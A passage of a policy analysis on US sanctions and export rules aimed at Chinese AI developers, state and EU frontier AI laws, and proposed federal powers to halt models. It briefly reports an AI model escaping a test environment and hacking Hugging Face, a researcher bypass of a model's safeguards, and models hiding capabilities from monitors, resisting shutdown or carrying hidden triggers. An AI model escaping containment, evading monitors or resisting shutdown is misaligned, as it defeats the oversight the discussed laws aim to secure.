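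A federal jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The dismissal does not undermine the sanctions, because the law behind them requires theft of trade secrets, not spying for a government. That law covers only thefts on or after January 5, 2023, which excludes much of Ding's copying. The State Department relied on what happened after that date, when he also moved the stolen files to his own computer.

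OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the five sanctions OFAC imposed on the MiraclePlus funds to carry out the decision. One blocks the funds' property and prohibits all transactions with them except imports of goods. The other four ban large bank loans, foreign exchange, bank transfers and significant investments. The blocking order already covers most of what these four forbid, but OFAC included them because the law requires at least five sanctions for each entity.

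Two general licenses, standing permissions that anyone may use, softened the effect of the sanctions. The first allows transactions that OFAC already permits under its rules on malicious hacking, including payments for certain legal services. The second gives people until January 19, 2027, to wind down existing business with the blocked entities, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

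The sanctions on MiraclePlus could affect far more companies than the sanctions on Zhisuan. OFAC treats a company as blocked if sanctioned parties own at least half of it, and a seed investor usually owns much less. Most start-ups that MiraclePlus has backed are therefore free to do business with Americans. But an American fund could not buy MiraclePlus's shares in one of them without a license, and a cautious fund might avoid the start-up altogether.

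### Emergency tools without an emergency

Congress passed the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* in December 2022, and Biden signed it in January 2023. It requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year, naming foreigners who knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant thefts of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must have materially contributed to, or be reasonably likely to cause, a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. "Knowingly" also covers people who should have known. The president can also name those who gave the thieves significant support, companies they control, and chief executives and directors.

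For each entity in the report, the president must choose at least five of twelve sanctions, from freezing its property to denying visas to its officers. He can waive them in the national interest if he gives Congress his reasons within 15 days.

The Act lets the president carry out the sanctions using all the authorities in section 203 of IEEPA, which lists the economic powers, and section 205, which lets the president issue regulations. It also applies IEEPA's penalties to anyone who breaks the sanctions. The Act does not mention the sections of IEEPA that require the president to find a foreign threat and declare an emergency.

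A sanctioned company could argue that the president had to declare an emergency before imposing sanctions under the 2022 Act. Section 203 of IEEPA grants its powers only at the times specified in another section, meaning during a declared emergency. Other sanctions laws state that this requirement does not apply, but the 2022 Act does not. The argument would probably fail, because Congress ordered the president to impose sanctions once he had made his findings, and an unstated condition would defeat that command. The president could also rely on the 2015 emergency over malicious hacking, which covers trade secrets stolen through computer networks.

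| | Order under IEEPA | The 2022 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A declared emergency | A finding about a theft, reported to Congress |
| Who can be a target | Whoever the order describes | Foreigners tied to a significant theft of trade secrets |
| How long it lasts | One year at a time, renewable without limit | Until January 5, 2030, unless Congress extends it |
| Who can end it | The president, or Congress over a likely veto | Congress, though the president can waive sanctions |

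The Act is narrower than an emergency order and depends less on one president, but a president must still be willing to name targets. The first designations came after three years, on February 24, 2026, against the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company, which does business as Operation Zero, and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Targets have little prospect of getting a court to intervene, since the Act gives the executive broad authority with limited judicial oversight, as Morgan Lewis' *New Act Authorizes Sanctions for Trade Secret Theft* (2023) warned.

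Ding's case fitted the Act easily because he copied secret files, but distillation fits less well. The Act borrows its definition of a trade secret from federal criminal law, which covers valuable business information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Anthropic sells Fable's answers to the public. A developer that distills the model uses many of these answers to work out how to imitate them, and never obtains the weights. Federal trade secret law treats reverse engineering, the study of a product to discover how it works, as a lawful way to learn a secret.

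The government could argue that the secret is the model's whole range of abilities rather than any single answer, and that Moonshot obtained it by deception if it used false accounts. The same federal law counts misrepresentation as an improper means. A court might accept this argument, especially since it would defer heavily to the government on security. But the government would need to show more than Kratsios did in July. It could not rely on copyright instead because, as Morgan Lewis notes, the Act does not cover copyright infringement.

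### Blocking foreign technology at the border

The powers discussed so far punish a foreign company. Under the emergency that Trump declared in May 2019, the government can also keep a company's technology out of the United States, even if the company has stolen nothing. Trump based the TikTok and WeChat orders on that emergency, but the Commerce Department's rules on information technology supply chains, which also rest on it, have lasted longer.

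The rules, which Commerce first issued in January 2021, cover hardware, software and services from companies that a foreign adversary such as China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. They expressly include technology used for artificial intelligence. If Commerce finds that a transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk, it can prohibit the transaction or require changes. It must first notify the parties and let them respond, a protection that Anthropic did not have in June 2026.

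Commerce first used the rules to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it acted against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It argued that Moscow could order the company to hand over Americans' data or install malicious code, since antivirus software has deep access to a computer. Kaspersky had to stop signing new American customers on July 20 and stop sending updates to existing ones on September 29. Commerce did not punish people who kept the software, and did not need to, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Kaspersky closed its American business.

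In January 2025 Commerce used the same authority for a whole class of products, barring Chinese and Russian software from the systems that connect new cars to the internet, starting with model year 2027. It could write a similar rule for AI, such as one that keeps Chinese models out of power plants and hospitals.

Commerce does not appear to have used the rules against a Chinese model, though the idea was still under discussion after July. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), written in September, described White House plans to ban businesses from using such models. The supply-chain rules would be the most natural basis for that ban. They could stop Moonshot from selling API access to Americans and American cloud companies from offering Kimi K3. An order modeled on the Kaspersky ban would have little effect on companies that had already downloaded the weights, because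 a model keeps working without updates. To reach those companies, Commerce would have to forbid use as well as supply, and then find out what software thousands of private businesses were running.

Dagher suggests restricting the supply of specialized training data instead. American companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor build this data for AI laboratories, and he writes that such data is also being sold to Chinese developers. Sellers in California are much easier to regulate than a file that anyone can copy, and he argues that existing law already allows the government to stop these sales.

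### Renting chips abroad

The measure with the clearest early effect on Chinese developers concerned another input, computing power. BIS had long required a license to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, which it confirmed in guidance issued on May 31 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). But a Chinese developer could still rent the same chips in someone else's data center, for instance in Malaysia. Commerce had been investigating one provider of such rentals, Megaspeed of Singapore, since 2024 over possible export violations. The case became a scandal in November 2026 because of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

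BIS's new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to send advanced chips anywhere if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

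That is a meaningful limit but not a complete ban. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If 760 H100s each performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, they would need

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (760 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 11 million seconds

or about four months. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model like V3, which came out in 2024, without using more than the permitted amount. Kimi K3 has about four times as many weights in total, and its successors will probably need far more computing power.

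The rule closes some obvious ways around the limit. Morrison Foerster explains that several data centers count as one if their operators network them to share work. The rule also applies when the owner of chips already abroad switches to Chinese customers. Separately, it requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, which the Bureau of Industry and Security does not consider a comparable threat.

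The rule rests on ECRA and controls the movement of chips, not remote use itself. One provision comes closer to controlling use by requiring data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit to get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS seems to be relying on operators' need for more chips, since their existing ones have already left the United States. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

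ECRA assigns export controls to the Commerce Department, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) makes the unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule and directed the bureau to issue it. The title uses the administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The rule came out as Trump was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. A similar wish to protect the trade truce may explain why Moonshot has not been sanctioned, though no official has confirmed this.

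Within a week, people familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026 but now faced a delay into 2027. The Business Times reported that data centers in Asia had begun looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The delays are forecasts from anonymous sources who may want to make the rule look effective or harmful, and the 90-day period had barely begun. But they describe harm to the companies that repeated angry statements since July had not caused.

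### What a designation could do to open weights

If OFAC designated Moonshot, American banks would freeze its money, American investors would have to stop dealing with it, and American customers would have to cancel their API subscriptions. Foreign banks would probably drop it too, to protect their access to dollars. This would badly hurt a company that wants to sell its services around the world or list its shares abroad.

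Sanctions on Moonshot would also affect American companies that host its models. Hugging Face, whose website is the main library of open models, would be providing a service to a sanctioned party if it kept Moonshot's account open. It would probably close the account and remove the files within hours, as GitHub did with Tornado Cash. Other people would then post copies under new names, and the many modified versions of Kimi that programmers produce would be difficult even to identify.

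The law is much less clear about an American company that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers. IEEPA covers property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the Fifth Circuit's Tornado Cash ruling limits property to things that a person can own. Moonshot does not own the American company's computers or its copy of the model's weights. It may own a copyright in the weights, but American copyright law protects only works with a human author, and a computer calculates the weights automatically. Using the model under Moonshot's free license might count as dealing in Moonshot's property if the copyright exists, but otherwise the government would struggle to identify any property in which Moonshot has an interest.

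The Berman Amendment could protect the weights even if they are property. Published weights are easier to defend as informational materials than API access is. They exist in full before anyone downloads them, so the Treasury rule that excludes unfinished work does not apply, and Moonshot publishes the same file for everyone instead of making it to order. The government would reply, as it did about encryption code, that people run weights rather than read them.

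Under Judge Patel's ruling in the encryption case, Commerce could remove the amendment's protection from an item by adding it to its control list. But the list's only entry for model weights exempted open models, and BIS deleted that entry in the November rule. The government therefore cannot currently use Patel's ruling against Kimi K3.

The measure's purpose would also matter under Judge Nichols's reading of the Berman Amendment in the TikTok case. Designating Moonshot to punish it for theft might pass that test, but banning Chinese models for spreading propaganda would not. Judge Beetlestone looked at effects instead, so she might object to any measure that cut Americans off from a published file. The 2022 Act would not avoid the problem, because it relies on the powers in section 203, which the amendment limits. The Act's ban on investment is a separate sanction and should survive either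 way.

Each measure therefore reaches a different part of a Chinese developer's business.

| Measure | What it can stop | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| OFAC designation, under IEEPA or the 2022 Act | Payments, API sales, American investment and services | Copies already downloaded, and perhaps new downloads |
| Entity List | Sales of American chips, software and technology to the developer | Americans' use of its models |
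| Supply-chain rules | Supply and hosting in the United States, and in principle business use | Use abroad, and most use that nobody reports |
| November 2026 chip rule | Large-scale rental of advanced chips abroad | Models the developer has already trained |

### American companies that use Chinese models

American businesses have much to lose from a broad ban. According to The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that companies including Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, capable and easy to adapt. Nearly 200 American start-ups have asked the government not to cut off access, though that figure comes from China's commerce ministry. A small company that has built its product around Kimi would have to pay to use an American laboratory's model or rebuild on a weaker open one.

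The committee chairs consider this dependence a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. Some of the risk is real, because a developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and nobody can rule that out by inspecting trillions of weights. A model that writes software for thousands of companies could introduce the same hidden weakness into all of them.

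In upholding the TikTok law, the Supreme Court relied on China's ability to collect Americans' data through the app. That argument does not apply to weights that an American company runs on its own servers, because they need not send anything to China. It does apply to Moonshot's own API and app, but banning those would hurt American businesses much less than banning the weights, because the businesses could still run the same model themselves.

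Officials also have an economic motive for sanctions that is easy to confuse with a security motive. Cheap Chinese models threaten the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which have publicly complained about distillation and would gain customers from a ban. Their complaints may be true, but their interest in a ban is a reason to ask for evidence before the government forbids a competitor's product, and for a remedy proportionate to the danger.

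The chairs' fairly limited proposal would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and support American open models as a replacement. The government could keep Chinese models out of contract work mostly through its purchasing rules, without declaring an emergency or facing a dispute over the Berman Amendment. The supply-chain rules could cover private operators of infrastructure. Under this proposal, a start-up could still use Kimi to sort customer emails.

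## AI laws passed by legislatures

Presidents and cabinet secretaries have governed frontier AI mostly with laws meant for other purposes, but legislatures in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed statutes specifically for frontier AI. These statutes mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. The American ones give officials no way to halt a dangerous model, something the Commerce Department did by letter in June 2026. Several federal proposals would create that power and limit it.

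### California's two attempts

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill than the one that became law. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut such a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that a test based on size and cost would miss small specialized models that might be just as dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security.

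Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which contains none of those three requirements. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how they protect the weights and what they would do in an emergency. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report on each new frontier model when releasing it. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours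 to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state attorney general can sue for a fine, which can reach $1 million per violation.

Each developer writes its own framework, so enforcement can depend on what the company meant. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. California does not appear to have sued over the matter or fined anyone under SB 53.

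SB 53 was in force when Amazon's researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, but it gave California no role because its list of critical incidents does not cover a bypass that researchers demonstrate without hurting anyone. The listed incidents include a catastrophe that has already happened, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls.

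### New York and Illinois

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted much of California's wording.

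New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As in California, its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but New York gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will collect the reports, and the attorney general can sue for fines. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has already opened registration for developers.

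Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, also takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles the other two laws but adds an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a first for a state. California's law requires no such audit, so the public has to rely on the attorney general, a whistleblower or a group like the Midas Project to notice when a company has ignored its own framework.

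### The European Union's model rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during negotiations that lasted until 2024. Developers had to start following these rules on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

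The EU's AI Act requires every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU to document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold that the American states use, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets deadlines for these reports of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, and calls for outside evaluators in many cases.

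The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must give the developer a hearing and find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No official has to approve a model before release. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer in the first four months of its new power.

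The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Legislators then moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. They left the duties on frontier developers largely unchanged.

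### Statutes beside an emergency order

| Measure | Time from proposal to force | Standard a company must meet | Enforcement | Power to stop a release | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | About a year | Its own published framework | Up to $1 million per violation, through a lawsuit | No | State legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
| RAISE Act | 22 months | Its own published framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, through a lawsuit | No | State legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
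| SB 315 | In force six months after signing | Its own published framework | Annual audits from 2028 | No | State legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
| EU AI Act, model rules | More than four years | The Act and a public code | Up to 3 percent of revenue, after a hearing | Yes, including recall | European Parliament and member governments |
| Typical emergency order | Hours or days | The order itself, often without reasons | Fines for each transaction, without proof of fault | Yes, if it finds a foreign element | The president or the agency, at once |

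The emergency order is much faster than legislation. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes, while even California's quick second attempt at an AI law took a year, or nearly two counting from SB 1047. At that pace, a legislature could not have regulated a dangerous model within a month of learning about it.

The delay lets companies argue their case before they lose anything. California's attorney general has to persuade a judge before a developer pays a fine, and European courts can cancel or reduce the Commission's fines. Lutnick's letter took effect before Anthropic could argue its case, and Anthropic had to negotiate afterward.

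SB 53 does not require proof of intent for every violation, but it excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. It also penalizes failures within a developer's control, such as not publishing a document or not filing a report, so a company can know that it has complied.

State fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine under California's SB 53 is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which the law's heavier duties begin. The top fixed penalty for a single export violation was $374,474 in 2025, so serving three forbidden requests from foreign customers could have cost Anthropic more than one violation of SB 53. A large developer that disliked the California law could pay the fine and carry on, though it would have to explain itself to customers and investors.

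### Washington against the state laws

Congress can override the state laws, and Republican leaders have tried to since 2025. That year the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to the Center for American Progress (2025).

Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court and agencies to consider withholding federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains the plan's weakness. A state law gives way to a federal statute or the Constitution, not to a president's policy, and Congress has passed no general AI statute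 that state laws could contradict.

The order's main constitutional argument is that differing state laws burden interstate commerce. Judges generally reject that claim unless a law discriminates against other states' businesses or its burden clearly exceeds its local benefits. The essay adds that online companies can now adapt their services to each state. This point applies better to rules about chatbots than to rules about training, because a developer can't train one version of a frontier model for California and another for Texas. But SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports, so a court would probably not find the burden excessive.

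The task force's best-known case concerns algorithmic discrimination, not frontier safety. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on the subject, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws, and Illinois passed its frontier law the following spring. No court appears to have struck down a frontier law because of the order.

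Senator Brian Schatz and five other Democrats introduced a bill in March 2026 to nullify the order and deny it funding, according to Legisletter's *S. 4216* (2026). The bill went to committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to displace state AI laws since December 2025.

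A bipartisan attempt followed in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state laws. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced how well its Mythos model could hack. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state regulation of AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

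The following month Obernolte introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

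### Three designs for halting a model

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government an explicit power to stop a model, which the states lack. A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, and an essay by Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, propose other versions of this power. All three appeared on July 23, 2026, about three weeks after Fable 5 returned.

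| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary | Independent review agency |
| What justifies it | An incident that has already occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | A credible and acute threat |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | 30 days, unless the agency confirms its finding |
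| Review in court | Within 60 days, in the D.C. Circuit | Only after a final order | Required |
| Highest civil fine | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation a day | Not specified |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that an OpenAI model had broken out of a testing environment that week and hacked Hugging Face.

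The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to keep the ability to cut off users or shut down a model it offers online. The duty would apply if the computing power used to develop the model would cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million a year from it. After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary could order the company to respond in proportion to the danger, up to a full shutdown.

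The definition of a covered incident is very broad in some places. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". One type of covered incident requires ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But the secretary could also act if a model hid a capability from a monitoring system or pursued a goal that its developer did not intend, even if nobody was harmed. Current models sometimes do these things, so an official who wanted a reason to shut one down could probably find one.

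In other places the definition is too narrow. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. The government could argue that the test ended when the model escaped, but the text is unclear on this. The printed draft is dated July 13, so the sponsors probably wrote the definition before they knew of the attack.

The secretary could act before anyone was hurt if the model itself misbehaved, for example by resisting a shutdown. But evidence that people could misuse a model would not count as a covered incident. So officials probably could not have used the bill to issue the June order, which responded to a bypass that researchers had demonstrated.

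The Next Web objects that the sitting administration would decide when to use the switch. The appeal process offers limited protection against misuse. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can go to the D.C. Circuit, but the bill sets no deadline for the judges. It also sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for lifting them.

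### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines an emergency power with permanent rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a "visibility bill at heart" that also carries a strong threat of enforcement.

The bill sets three tiers of requirements for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of these developers must publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in recent AI spending must also publish a framework, register each year and hire an auditor. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending must let a licensed private verifier examine them continuously. Most violations carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

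The verifier must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It must report at least every six months and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. But the developer chooses and pays the verifier, which gives the verifier a commercial reason to be lenient. The bill also makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, but it removes one of an auditor's usual reasons to be careful.

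The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the commerce secretary, who signed the June letter, an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. The secretary could use this power even if no foreign customer, investor or spy were involved, so the act would cover the Texas laboratory, which IEEPA probably does not.

The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without advance notice if the danger were too urgent to allow it. The order would have to identify the danger, set conditions for its removal and go to Congress within three days. The developer could demand a hearing, see the evidence and get a decision within 30 days, and the secretary would bear the burden of proof. A longer order would require written findings, and each renewal would require new ones.

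If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic would have known what case it had to answer. It would also have had a good defense, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with cyberweapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic said that several less capable public models could do what Fable 5 had done. The government would have had to rebut that claim or identify another danger.

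Anthropic would still not have reached a judge any sooner. The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except for claims that the law is unconstitutional. A provisional order can last 45 days, more than twice as long as the June shutdown. Officials could therefore take a model off the market, extract promises from its developer and withdraw the order before any court could rule on whether the danger was real. The hearing makes this harder, but the secretary or the secretary's appointee conducts it.

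The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency power the only lawful way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would stop a president from using IEEPA or the export laws for that purpose. But the rule depends on the official's reason, so Commerce could send another letter like the one in June and say it feared Russian military intelligence rather than a catastrophe. The developer could sue, but would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

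If Congress passed both bills as written, they would conflict. The FRONTIER Act would override any other law that authorizes such restrictions without expressly referring to it, and the Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. A shutdown order from the homeland security secretary might then be unenforceable in the emergencies the Kill Switch Act is meant to address.

Only the federal attorney general could enforce the TikTok law, and Trump chose not to enforce it. The bill avoided this weakness for most of its ordinary duties by letting state attorneys general opt in and sue over them, so one administration could not easily ignore those duties. In exchange, the states would give up their own frontier rules. Only the federal government could enforce an emergency order, and no state could order a shutdown if a future administration did not want to use the emergency power.

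Other critics think the approach gives government too much control. The Cato Institute objected to the June draft because its private verifiers depend heavily on the government. It prefers voluntary standards and having courts apply existing law, and it cites the June shutdown as a warning about the risk to speech. The emergency power would face the same First Amendment questions as the earlier measures, although clear authority from Congress would answer an objection based on the major questions doctrine.

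### Amodei's outline

Dario Amodei has asked for a wider power than either House bill would create. His June 2026 proposal already included mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He published a fuller outline on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation but rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

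*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the plan. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. They would have to submit the model to testing by the government or licensed evaluators, and give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Officials could block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk were unacceptable, but only through a "well-defined administrative process".

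Amodei's remaining two principles would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry and make a developer wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of Axios reporting, puts the wait at 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model, and says it has postponed training its next one from November to January.

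White House adviser David Sacks calls the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Although he is a critic of the technology industry, Dave Karpf has a similar worry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to Amodei's September essay on the same subject, Karpf agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He thinks society should not let the leader of that race set its pace.

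Some parts of Amodei's plan fit the charge better than others. Mandatory tests and resident evaluators would cost Anthropic little, because it already accepts them, while a smaller rival would have to pay for them. A limit on the whole industry's progress could also preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins. But the waiting period would fall hardest on the developer with the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic. The power to block releases also fits poorly with the idea that Anthropic expects to control the government, since officials had used a cruder version of that power against the company five months earlier.

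Who would write the details of a law matters more than Amodei's motives. A law could exempt smaller firms, as the FRONTIER Act does for its most expensive duties, and bar companies from choosing their own evaluators. Without such provisions, the charge of regulatory capture would be hard to rebut, even if he is sincere.

The outline leaves open what counts as "unacceptable risk." The term could mean a probable catastrophe or a model that embarrasses the government, and a careful process cannot make up for a standard that vague. Amodei also pairs domestic limits with stricter export controls on China, because a slowdown that applied only to American companies would let Chinese ones catch up.

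### Rasser's middle course

Rasser thinks the government lacked any option in June between doing nothing and switching off two models worldwide. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a permanent agency with four levels of response:

- For a narrow bypass of a model's safeguards, the developer would have to fix it and monitor the result.
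- If a model gave moderate help to criminals, the agency could limit access and require better logging.
- A high-risk capability with weak safeguards would lead to temporary restrictions until the developer improved them.
- Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order.

On this scale, the Fable 5 bypass would have required a patch if Anthropic's description was accurate, and would have justified at least temporary restrictions if Sacks's was. Anthropic produced a patch within weeks anyway. The agency would have to determine which description was right.

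Developers would submit each frontier model for review 30 days before release. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then issue a temporary order. Seventy-two hours sounds too short, since developers spend months testing their own models, but Rasser answers that the agency would compare the claim with results from the earlier review. This answer seems reasonable for a known technique like the one Amazon's researchers reported, but less so for a capability that nobody had thought to test.

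Rasser responds to the charge of capture by arguing that the existing arrangement is already captured. The June shutdown began when Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' findings to the treasury secretary, and officials settled the matter in private without independent checks. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and sells its own models, so it had interests on both sides. Rasser concludes that any statutory agency would carry less risk of capture than the existing arrangement.

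Rasser overstates the point. A company that captures a permanent agency could shape every rival's releases for years, whereas persuading a cabinet secretary wins it one decision, which in June lasted 18 days. Rasser proposes protections, including staggered terms for the agency's leaders, published findings, competing evaluators and limits on officials moving to industry. These would reduce the danger of capture, but not always below the danger of companies persuading a cabinet secretary.

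Funding may be a bigger obstacle. Rasser wants to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. He cites proposals that would give it $84 million to $100 million a year. If Congress required model reviews but did not pay for enough reviewers, a backlog could delay the 30-day reviews, giving each developer a reason to seek a private exception.

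He would also make the agency's authority expire unless Congress renewed it, so that legislators would have to examine the agency's performance. But Congress could miss the deadline, as it repeatedly did with the Export Administration Act.

### A new Congress

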